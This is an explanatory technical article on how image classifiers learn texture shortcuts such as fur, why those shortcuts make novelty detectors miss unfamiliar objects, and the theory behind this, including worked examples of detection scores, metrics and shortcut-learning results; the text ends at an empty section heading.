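# Texture shortcuts in image classifiers and the failure to detect unfamiliar objects

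## The furry-animal example and the ideas it relies on

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as the species in a field guide. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Such a network picks a category for every picture, even when the object belongs to none of them. Novelty detection tries to flag those objects, usually by checking how sure the classifier is of its answer or how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. Such a detector works from numbers the classifier computes, so it can use only the properties of a picture that the classifier has learned to extract.

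*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019), a preprint later published at the 2020 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, describes a simple way for a classifier to miss an unfamiliar object. Suppose that only one kind of animal in the training and test pictures has fur. A classifier can then recognise that animal by its fur, ignore its shape, and still score well on the test. When it is shown a furry animal that has a different shape and was not in the training pictures, the classifier labels it as the familiar animal and does not flag it as unfamiliar.

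Ahmed and Courville called the example "contrived". They used it to motivate an extra training task that they proposed as a remedy, and tested detectors separately by withholding one class at a time from training. But the example reflects a practical concern about services such as iNaturalist, which suggest a species for photographs that naturalists upload. Ahmed and Courville wanted a possible new species to trigger a request for expert help, since a confident misidentification would hide the discovery.

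### How a classifier learns, and what its test can miss

Suppose a classifier for cats, frogs and snakes receives a picture of a rabbit. Each picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers turn the grid into a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the representation, and a final layer combines those numbers into one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

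During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the right label and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights so that the right label would have received a higher probability. It does this repeatedly for every picture in the training set. The network can learn to rely on any property of the pictures that makes the right label more probable, whether fur or outlines, because the procedure doesn't specify which properties to use.

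To check the result, engineers hold back some of the pictures as a test set. They usually split one collection at random, so the training and test pictures come from the same source. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training pictures, but it cannot expose one that recognises cats by their fur alone, because every cat in the test set is furry and every frog and snake is bare. A rule based on fur and a rule based on the whole animal pick out the same test pictures as cats, so they get the same score if they also tell frogs from snakes in the same way.

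In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called rules of this sort shortcuts. By their definition, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on the usual tests but stops working when the conditions become harder. They gave the example of a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used, among other cues, the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the researchers removed the link between location and class.

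That network was small, with three fully connected layers. A convolutional network, the standard design for photographs during most of the 2010s, could not have taken this shortcut, because its structure makes location hard to use. So the stars and moons example shows that test data from the same source as the training data doesn't reveal shortcuts, but we can't infer from it which shortcuts an ordinary photograph classifier takes.

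Most of the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues collected fail on familiar things in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach because the grass is missing. A rule based on fur, by contrast, could go on labelling cats correctly for years despite new backgrounds, lighting and cameras. Its weakness appears only when the classifier is shown something that isn't one of its classes.

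### Texture, global shape and local shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", which means roughly that any patch looks much like any other. Fur and skin are textures by this definition. A single bottle isn't, because its neck looks different from its base, but a picture crammed with bottles is.

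Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguished global shape, the outline of the whole object, from local shape, the contours of its parts. They separated the two by cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the squares. In a photograph of a cat, shuffling a 3-by-3 grid destroys the cat's outline but may leave an ear or a paw whole. A 6-by-6 grid breaks up the ears and paws too. Both grids leave the texture of the fur almost unchanged.

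The example depends on the scale of the cues a classifier uses. A rabbit has fur like a cat's, but its ears and body have different outlines. A classifier that relied on ear contours would also ignore most of the animal, yet it might well be less confident about the rabbit, and it might mistake a fox for a cat because their ears have similar shapes. The titles of the two papers suggest that researchers disagree about which cues ordinary classifiers use. Burgert and colleagues emphasize local shape, while the 2018 paper emphasizes texture. If Burgert and colleagues are right, the detector may miss unfamiliar animals that have familiar parts, whatever their coats look like.

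### Which changes should raise an alarm

Almost every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way, so a detector that flagged every difference would be useless. Researchers divide the differences into two types, and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the usual definitions. In a covariate shift, the pictures change but the right label for any given picture stays the same, as when a picture is taken at night. Formally, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not, where x is the picture and y is its label. In a semantic shift, the pictures come from classes that have no label in the training set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system that has never had a bicycle class.

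For most purposes, a good system should cope with the night-time picture and flag the bicycle. Ahmed and Courville argued that a system should be robust to camera and image-compression artefacts but treat a change in the object's identity as novel. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pointed to medical imaging as an exception, because the stakes can justify rejecting any picture that departs from the training data, including a new type of scan. In the survey's terminology, "novelty detection" and "semantic anomaly detection" are the same problem, and "open-set recognition" adds the requirement that the system still label the known classes correctly. "Out-of-distribution detection", or OOD detection, is the broadest term, although in practice it mostly refers to semantic shift as well.

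Existing detectors do not separate changes of appearance from new classes very well. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but the picture's familiarity ranking fell by 38.4% and 39.6% under two recent detection methods. Across their wider experiments, newer methods reacted more strongly to changes of appearance than to new classes.

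What counts as semantic depends on the task and the training labels. Ahmed and Courville noted that a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly in scene recognition, but in object recognition the bed is still a bed, and its surroundings should not affect how it is classified. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, considered a classifier with separate classes for collies, huskies and chihuahuas, for which a beagle is clearly a new class. If the classifier instead has a single "dog" class, the beagle belongs to a known class and only looks slightly unusual.

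The furry-animal example is open to an objection. If all the furry animals in the collection were labelled "cat" and nothing else was, the pictures fit "furry animal" just as well as "cat", and a classifier that accepts the rabbit has made no mistake given its evidence. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky raised the same difficulty about a classifier for dogs and vehicles. It could equally be described as a classifier for animals and vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat should count as novel. The furry-animal example needs the assumption, which Ahmed and Courville state openly, that the task is to recognise kinds of object. The label "cat" means the species, and the people using the system know that even if the pictures alone cannot show it.

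### Turning a classifier into a detector

A common kind of detector computes one number for each picture and compares it with a threshold. It accepts pictures on one side of the threshold as known, and either sends the rest to a person or labels them "unknown".

The simplest such number is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. It comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If zₖ is the logit for class k, the probability of that class is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the classes. Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 1 for frog and 0 for snake. The probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the MSP is 0.94. A less clear picture with logits of 2, 1 and 1 has an MSP of 0.58. With a threshold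 of 0.8, the detector accepts the first picture and flags the second.

The top probability by itself is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The method still works because unfamiliar pictures tend to score lower than familiar ones, and a threshold relies only on that tendency. But if the network's logits for a furry animal depend only on the fur, and the rabbit's fur resembles a cat's, the rabbit's logits will also be close to 4, 1 and 0. The two pictures will then get nearly the same score, so a threshold can't reliably separate them.

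A second approach skips the probabilities and works with the representation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture's representation lies from the nearest known class. The steps are:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and average the representations of each class, which gives a centre μ for cats, another for frogs and another for snakes.
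2. Measure how the features vary around those centres, and how they vary together. This gives one table of numbers, the covariance matrix Σ, which all the classes share.
3. For a new picture with representation f, compute the squared distance (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) to each centre and keep the smallest.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a deviation counts for more on a feature that normally varies little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 units from the centre adds 9 to the squared distance on a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 3.

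Lee and colleagues argued that the representation characterises abnormal pictures better than the probabilities do, because the final layer is fitted so closely to the labels. In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar input. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the known pictures. MSP then accepted 67.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5%, which two further refinements reduced to 3.6%. This is weak evidence about rabbits, because house numbers look nothing like animals. The Mahalanobis score may catch a rabbit that MSP misses if some feature in the representation responds to the animal's shape, but both scores fail if the network has discarded shape before the representation.

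### Measuring how well a detector works

The figure in the house-number test is FPR@95, a standard measure. Two other measures are also widely used, and a small invented example shows how the three differ. A detector receives 25 pictures, of which 20 show cats, frogs and snakes and five show animals from outside the list, including the rabbit. It ranks the pictures from most to least novel, and the five outsiders land at positions 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25. The rabbit is last because its fur gives it a higher MSP than any of the real cats.

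| Position of the novel picture | Known pictures below it | Share of pictures down to this point that are novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 5 | 18 of 20 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 10 | 14 of 20 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| 25 (the rabbit) | 0 of 20 | 5/25 = 0.20 |

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen novel picture as more novel than a randomly chosen known one. Five novel and 20 known pictures make 100 pairs. The detector ranks 72 of them correctly (20 + 20 + 18 + 14 + 0), so its AUROC is 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

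Average precision uses the last column. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are novel, and recall is the share of novel pictures that are flagged. As the threshold moves down the list, each newly flagged novel picture raises recall by one fifth, and average precision weights the precision at that point by this increase. The result here is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.64. Guessing would score about 0.20, the share of novel pictures in the test.

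FPR@95 is the share of novel pictures that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Accepting 19 of the 20 known pictures means rejecting only the most suspicious one, at position 3. The novel pictures at positions 1 and 2 are also rejected and the other three are accepted, so the FPR@95 is 3/5, or 0.60. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.95. The name, short for "false positive rate", can be confusing because *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats the known pictures as the positives, whereas Ahmed and Courville's average precision treats the novel ones as the positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows Liang and colleagues' convention.

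Of the three measures, only average precision depends on how rare novel pictures are. If the test includes ten copies of every known picture and the scores don't change, AUROC stays at 0.72 and FPR@95 at 0.60, but average precision falls to 0.44, because each novel picture ranked below any known pictures now has ten times as many above it. Ahmed and Courville preferred average precision for this reason, since new species are rare in the field and someone has to look through the false alarms. But all three measures are averages over many pictures, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss the one unfamiliar furry animal every time.

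### Three claims in one example

The thought experiment contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One idea the example relies on is that the shortcut is sufficient for the task. On the training and test pictures, a rule that identifies the furry animal by its fur alone has to do about as well as one that uses the whole animal. This is a claim about the pictures, not about any network. The example makes it true by assuming that only one animal has fur. In a real collection with many furry species, someone has to measure how well texture alone distinguishes the animals.

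The example also relies on real networks taking the shortcut. They might not, even if fur is enough to tell the classes apart, because a cat also differs from a snake in shape and a network could use both. Long and colleagues modelled each class as a round cloud of points about a centre, with a linear classifier on top. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the classifier's output depends only on the directions in which the centres of the known classes differ. If a new class differs from a known one only in other directions, the difference doesn't affect the output. Their simulation supported this. The AUROC of MSP was about 0.51 for new classes of that kind and about 0.80 for new classes that differed along a direction that also separated the known classes.

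The theorem covers the beagle in the merged "dog" class, but it does not cover the rabbit, because shape helps separate cats from snakes. Suppose each animal has one number for fur and one for shape, with the average cat at (1, 1) and the average snake at (−1, −1). A linear model trained on only these two classes puts equal weight on the two numbers. The average cat then scores 2, while a creature with a cat's fur and an intermediate shape, at (1, 0), scores 1, so the model is less confident that it is a cat. A classifier that used fur alone would give both animals a score of 1. The furry-animal example therefore works only if training favours one useful cue and neglects another that is just as useful. This linear model does not do that, though deep networks may.

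The remaining claim is that the detector misses the novel animal as a result. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network having no incentive to learn features that don't help it tell the known classes apart. That seems right, but it doesn't single out texture, since dogs and cats also share four legs, a tail and a face, and often appear against similar backgrounds. To show that texture caused the failure, an experiment would have to vary the fur while holding the rest of the animal fixed, and show that the detector catches the novel animal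 once the shared fur is gone.

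## Theory: why training can keep one cue and neglect another

The linear model of cats and snakes put equal weight on fur and shape because the two inputs were equally strong, so a furry creature with an unfamiliar shape scored lower than a cat. If fur is the stronger input, the same training procedure produces a model that relies mainly on fur, even though either cue alone is enough to classify every training picture correctly.

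### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from cars. It receives two numbers for each picture, one for fur and one for cat shape. A cat enters as (3, 1) and a car as (−3, −1). The two cues are equally reliable, but the fur signal is three times as large.

The classifier multiplies fur by a weight w₁ and shape by a weight w₂, and adds the results to get a logit z. With two classes one logit is enough, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then lowers the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. For each picture, it changes the weights by

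η × (1 − p) × y × (fur, shape)

where η is a small step size, p is the current probability of the right label, and y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a car. The term 1 − p is the error signal, which is 0.5 at the start and approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cat pushes the weights in the direction +1 × (3, 1). A car pushes them in the direction −1 × (−3, −1), which is also (3, 1).
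2. The weights started at zero and every push has the same direction, so they always equal (3c, c) for some number c that grows during training.
3. A cat's logit is 3c × 3 + c × 1, or 9c from fur and c from shape. The ratio is 9:1 because the strength of fur counts twice: it makes the weight grow three times as fast, and the larger weight then multiplies a larger input.
4. When the logit reaches 5, c is 0.5. Fur contributes 4.5 and shape 0.5, and the cat's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993.
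5. A furry animal that looks as unlike a cat in shape as a car does enters as (3, −1). Its logit is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. A detector that accepts anything above 0.95 accepts it as a cat.

This also happens when fur is only twice as strong, not three times. The contributions are then 4 and 1, so the strange animal gets a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953, which just passes. If the cues are equally strong, the animal gets a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

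A threshold of 0.99 would reject the strange animal in this example and accept every cat, because every cat scores exactly 0.993. But real cats vary, and with the same weights, a cat whose fur input is 2.33 instead of 3 has a logit of 4, the same as the strange animal. A threshold that rejects the animal would therefore also reject any cat whose fur input is at least 22% lower than usual.

### Why the optimiser decides the split

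The training pictures do not determine the 9:1 ratio. Any weights that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 5 give every cat a logit of 5 and every car a logit of −5, so they all have the same training loss. Their logits differ only for animals that combine the cues in a new way.

| Solution | Weights (fur, shape) | Cat's logit | Strange animal's logit | Strange animal's probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
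| Fur only | (1.67, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Gradient descent from zero | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Adam from zero | (1.25, 1.25) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Shape only | (0, 5) | 5 | −5 | 0.007 |

Adam is an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This cancels fur's advantage in learning speed, so both weights grow equally and the ratio of the contributions is 3:1. In this example, the choice of optimiser alone determines whether a detector with a threshold of 0.95 flags the animal.

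The optimiser has this freedom only because fur and shape always indicate the same label in training. Suppose the training set also contains fur coats, represented as (3, −1) and labelled "not a cat". Each coat moves the weights in the direction (−3, 1), lowering the weight on fur and raising the weight on shape. Any optimiser must now make the weight on shape more than three times the weight on fur to classify all the pictures correctly.

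A few pictures that contradict a shortcut may not stop a larger model from relying on it, because the model can memorise them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs. One input always gave the right label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as strong but was right only 90% of the time. The other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on examples where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the noise to fit the hundred or so exceptions in the training data and the shortcut to fit the rest.

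Puli and colleagues traced this to a known property of gradient descent. If a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, training with log-loss moves the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 on the correct side. In the cat-and-car example, the weights (0.3, 0.1) achieve this with a length of 0.316. Fur alone would need a weight of 0.333, and shape alone a weight of 1. A stronger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same logit, so the max-margin solution relies on it more. Puli and colleagues proved that a max-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if the shortcut is strong enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs.

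### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The linear model relies less on shape but still uses it, whereas a network with hidden layers can ignore a useful cue completely. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this as an extreme form of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that cue alone. If one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it needs four.

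They proved a version of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Their data contained two cues that each predicted the label perfectly, one needing a single cut to separate the classes and the other needing two. After training, the weights on the simpler cue were large, while those on the other had barely changed from their random starting values. This held even when the simpler cue left a much narrower gap between the classes.

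They also built pictures by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the test pictures hardly changed the logits, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, fully connected networks relied on a simple cue that was right 95% of the time rather than on more complex cues that were always right.

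Shah and colleagues warned that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities could fail for this reason, and cited the MSP baseline as an example.

A network that has learned the easy cue doesn't go on to learn the harder one, because the error signal fades. In the example with cats and cars, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.0067 by the time the logit reaches 5, so each picture then changes the weights about 75 times less than it did at the start. Once the network can classify the training pictures confidently by fur, they do almost nothing more to teach it shape.

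*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a model where a frequent feature slowed the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba, Courville and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. This happens in the linear example, where shape contributes 2.5 to a logit of 5 when the cues are equally strong, but only 0.5 when fur is three times as strong. They proved that starvation occurs under log-loss in a simplified setting with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. Their proof treats the network as so wide that its output is effectively linear in its weights.

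The researchers also showed the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. The network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points, which normally takes a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam did not produce a curved boundary again, so Adam, which helped in the linear example, does not always fix the problem.

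Pezeshki and colleagues listed "excessive invariance" among the consequences of starvation, meaning that a network can confidently classify an input that is very unlike the training data. The furry animal with a strange shape is one such input. They also noted that starvation can be useful. If the dominant cue is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring weaker cues prevents the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

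The order in which a network learns also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser, in two-layer linear networks with squared-error loss. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that learning proceeds in stages for some nonlinear two-layer networks with particular training data, but no proof yet covers the whole of training in deeper ones.

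### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

In a real network, a cue's strength can't be read from a single input, so theorists often use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output for another. In the linear example, the kernel is the product of the two pictures' fur inputs plus the product of their shape inputs. It is 9 + 1 = 10 for two cats, and 9 − 1 = 8 for a cat and the strange furry animal. Every step that raises a cat's logit raises the strange animal's by 8/10 as much, so the animal's logit is 4 when the cats' logits reach 5.

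For a large collection of pictures, the kernel can be split into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the pictures. If the network is extremely wide and the loss is squared error, training fits each pattern independently. The error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is the training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue therefore takes a tenth of the time to learn.

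Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved that shortcuts correspond to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They assumed a linear, infinitely wide network trained with squared-error loss on pictures that form round clusters, where the clusters with the shortcut contain most of the pictures. A pattern's eigenvalue grows with the share of pictures in its cluster and with the distance of the cluster's centre from zero. The network learns the shortcut first because it learns patterns with larger eigenvalues earlier.

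A cue learned first need not dominate in the end, so they also calculated the final weights. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight for a cluster is π/(V + π), where π is its share of the pictures and V is the average variance within clusters. If one cluster has 90% of the pictures and another has 10%, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5 when V is 0.1. When V is 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.990, so the imbalance hardly matters. The shortcut therefore keeps its advantage only because pictures within a cluster differ from one another. This part of the analysis assumes a linear network and squared error, but not infinite width.

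The result also qualifies Puli and colleagues' explanation. Lim and colleagues showed that strongly penalising large outputs, which stops the network from maximising its margins, makes the log-loss solution approach the squared-error solution, which still relies on the shortcut. Max-margin training therefore can't be the only cause.

They then tested a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces. They measured how well a label matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, adapting availability, or ease of extraction, from Hermann and colleagues' theory. The shortcut labels matched better than the true ones. Because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, the test shows that the labels a network follows align with the kernel, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel can predict a shortcut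 in advance.

The theorem fits the furry-animal example only in part. Lim and colleagues considered shortcuts that gain their advantage from the number of pictures and are wrong in some pictures. In the furry-animal example, fur is never wrong, and it can gain an advantage only by being a stronger signal. A more distant cluster centre raises the eigenvalue but can also lower the final weight, so Lim and colleagues restricted their conclusions to clusters whose centres are at similar distances.

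### A shortcut in competition with XOR

The kernel analysis is exact only for very simple networks. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a nonlinear network throughout training. An example consists of d inputs, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (the XOR rule), so neither of them predicts the label alone. The third input is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

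The network has two layers of weights, both trained on fresh batches of examples with logistic loss, the two-class form of log-loss. Early in training, the network's responses to the shortcut and to XOR both grow, but the initial gradient for the shortcut is about √d times as large. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, the error signal fades and the response to XOR almost stops growing. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the network would have learned XOR with a comparable amount of training.

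The proof requires the exceptions to be very rare, with a share that shrinks faster than 1/log d. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some of the network's units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar partially analyzed this case for a single unit but did not give a full proof. The furry-animal example has no exceptions, so it resembles the case in which the network relies on the shortcut.

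*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites the XOR result and gradient starvation together as establishing that such competition occurs. It is less clear whether fur and shape compete in this way. The shortcut in the theorem is a single input, so it is more like a coloured mark in the corner of a picture than a texture. No single pixel indicates fur, because a hair may be lighter or darker than its neighbours, so a network has to compare nearby pixels to detect it.

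### When every known animal has fur

In the examples with cats and cars, fur was useful because only one class had it. If the classifier instead has to tell cats from rabbits, both classes have fur, so each cat example raises the fur weight and each rabbit example lowers it. With equal numbers of each, these updates cancel and the weight stays at zero. A cat-shaped creature without fur then gets the same logit as a cat.

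The detector can miss a furry animal with a new shape if only one of several classes is furry, because training keeps fur as a cue and may neglect shape. It can miss a creature without fur if every class is furry, since fur then doesn't help distinguish the classes and training may neglect it.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about the second situation. They studied classifiers whose training pictures all come from one domain, such as X-rays, and called the features that identify the domain "domain features". Their theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits of information that a provides about b, and it is zero if the two are independent.

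Let x be a picture, y its label and z its representation. The representation is sufficient if I(x; y | z) = 0, which means that once we know z, the picture reveals nothing more about the label. The whole picture is sufficient, and so is a record of the label alone. A sufficient representation is minimal if we could compute it from any other sufficient representation, so it contains nothing unnecessary. The information bottleneck loss combines the two aims:

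L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term penalizes all the information z contains about the picture. The second rewards the information z contains about the label, and β sets the balance between them.

The theorem assumes that a picture consists of two independent parts, domain features x_d and class features x_y, and that x_y determines the label. It concludes that any sufficient representation with the lowest possible loss has I(x_d; z) = 0, so it contains no information about the domain features. The proof has four steps:

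1. The network always gives the same picture the same representation, so I(x; z) equals H(z), and the loss becomes H(z) − β I(z; y).
2. Every sufficient representation contains all the information about the label that the picture offers. The second term is therefore the same for all of them, and the best one has the smallest H(z).
3. H(z) can't be smaller than the information about the label. A representation built from x_y alone can reach this minimum, for example by recording only the label.
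4. A representation built from x_d alone says nothing about the label, so it isn't sufficient. One that uses both parts needs extra bits to record something about x_d, so its loss is higher. Only representations built from x_y remain, and x_d is independent of those.

Suppose cats and rabbits are equally common, and half of each have long fur. Recording the species takes one bit, and recording fur length takes a second. The second bit doesn't help predict the species, so the network reaches the lowest loss only by discarding it. Yang and colleagues gave the example of a model that ignores colour when it classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur.

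### How far the collapse theorem applies

The theorem doesn't cover the original furry-animal example, in which fur and shape both predict the label and are far from independent. A representation that records only "cat" or "car" is minimal, and a network could compute it from either cue. On the training pictures, both cues could be inferred perfectly from this representation because they always agree. We therefore can't tell from the theorem which cue the network used.

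The theorem also doesn't cover the case where all the training animals have exactly the same kind of fur. A feature that never varies has zero entropy, and the proof excludes such features. Mutual information with a constant is always zero, even for a network that would react strongly if the fur disappeared. The theorem applies to features that vary in training without predicting the label, such as fur length in the example above.

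Exact independence is also a strong assumption. If rabbits have softer fur than cats on average, fur helps to predict the species, and a sufficient representation may have to keep some information about fur.

The assumption of full compression is harder to defend. Ordinary training minimises log-loss, which does not penalise storing extra information about the picture. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and their results suggest that it usually doesn't. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network on narrow collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and food, and tested whether detectors could reject pictures from unrelated sources. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the known pictures, MSP accepted 38.9% of the unrelated ones and the Mahalanobis score accepted 16.2%, averaged over ten collections. If the representations had lost all information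 about the domain, both figures should have been close to 95%.

Some of the surviving information may have come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. But another ResNet-50, reportedly trained from scratch with a different loss, also kept much of this information, and the Mahalanobis score accepted 34.7% of the unrelated pictures.

The final layer can lose information that the representation still contains. When the network trained on slides of colon tissue received close-ups of surface textures, MSP accepted 96.1% of them and the Mahalanobis score only 13.2%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 53% for handwritten digits on a medical classifier. In the detailed results for colon tissue, 53% is MSP's average over eight sets of unrelated pictures, and the figure for digits is 38.2%.)

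To cover partial compression, Yang and colleagues used Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for any decision based on limited information. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the domain. If the representation carries I bits about which is which, the error rate e must satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

If a representation keeps 0.9 bits of information about the domain, the detector's error rate is at least 1.3%. With 0.5 bits it is at least 11%, and with 0.1 bits at least 32%. So a representation that keeps only a little of this information can't support a reliable detector, even if the collapse is incomplete.

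This extension doesn't show how much information training will leave. The theorem is about information measured on the training pictures, which all come from one domain, but the inequality needs information measured on a mixture of domains, and neither result converts one quantity into the other. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly, and that a detector may perform badly because it uses the available information poorly. They regard the success of domain filtering, a remedy that adds a separate pretrained network, as further support for their explanation. However, domain filtering would also help a detector that had used the original representation badly.

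### Which cue is easiest in real photographs

These results explain why training can neglect shape if fur is the stronger or simpler cue, but they don't show that fur is stronger or simpler. If shape were three times as strong as fur in the example with cats and cars, shape would contribute 4.5 to a cat's logit and fur would contribute 0.5. The strange furry animal would then get a logit of −4 and a probability of 0.018, and the detector would easily flag it.

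One obstacle is that theorists have no agreed way to divide a photograph into cues. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial pictures because features had no general, rigorous definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut, and proposes one that compares two features by the model's performance on examples where they conflict.

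The formal definitions also don't match the cues that people would name. Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature as a direction of variation, extracted mathematically from the network's response to the training set. Fur and shape always change together in the example with cats and cars, so they count as a single feature under this definition, and it makes no sense to ask which one starves the other.

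The measure that Lim and colleagues used has the same limitation. It scores a cue by the labels the cue would give the training pictures. If fur and shape give the same label for every picture, they get the same score, even if the network uses them differently. To find out which cue a network relies on, researchers need pictures for which the two cues give different labels.

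## Controlled experiments with cues built into the images

Researchers can separate the cues by building the pictures themselves. They choose which cues predict the label during training, then test the network on pictures where the cues indicate different labels. If they change one cue in the training pictures and keep everything else the same, they can also tell whether that cue caused the network's behaviour.

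### Choosing between equally good cues

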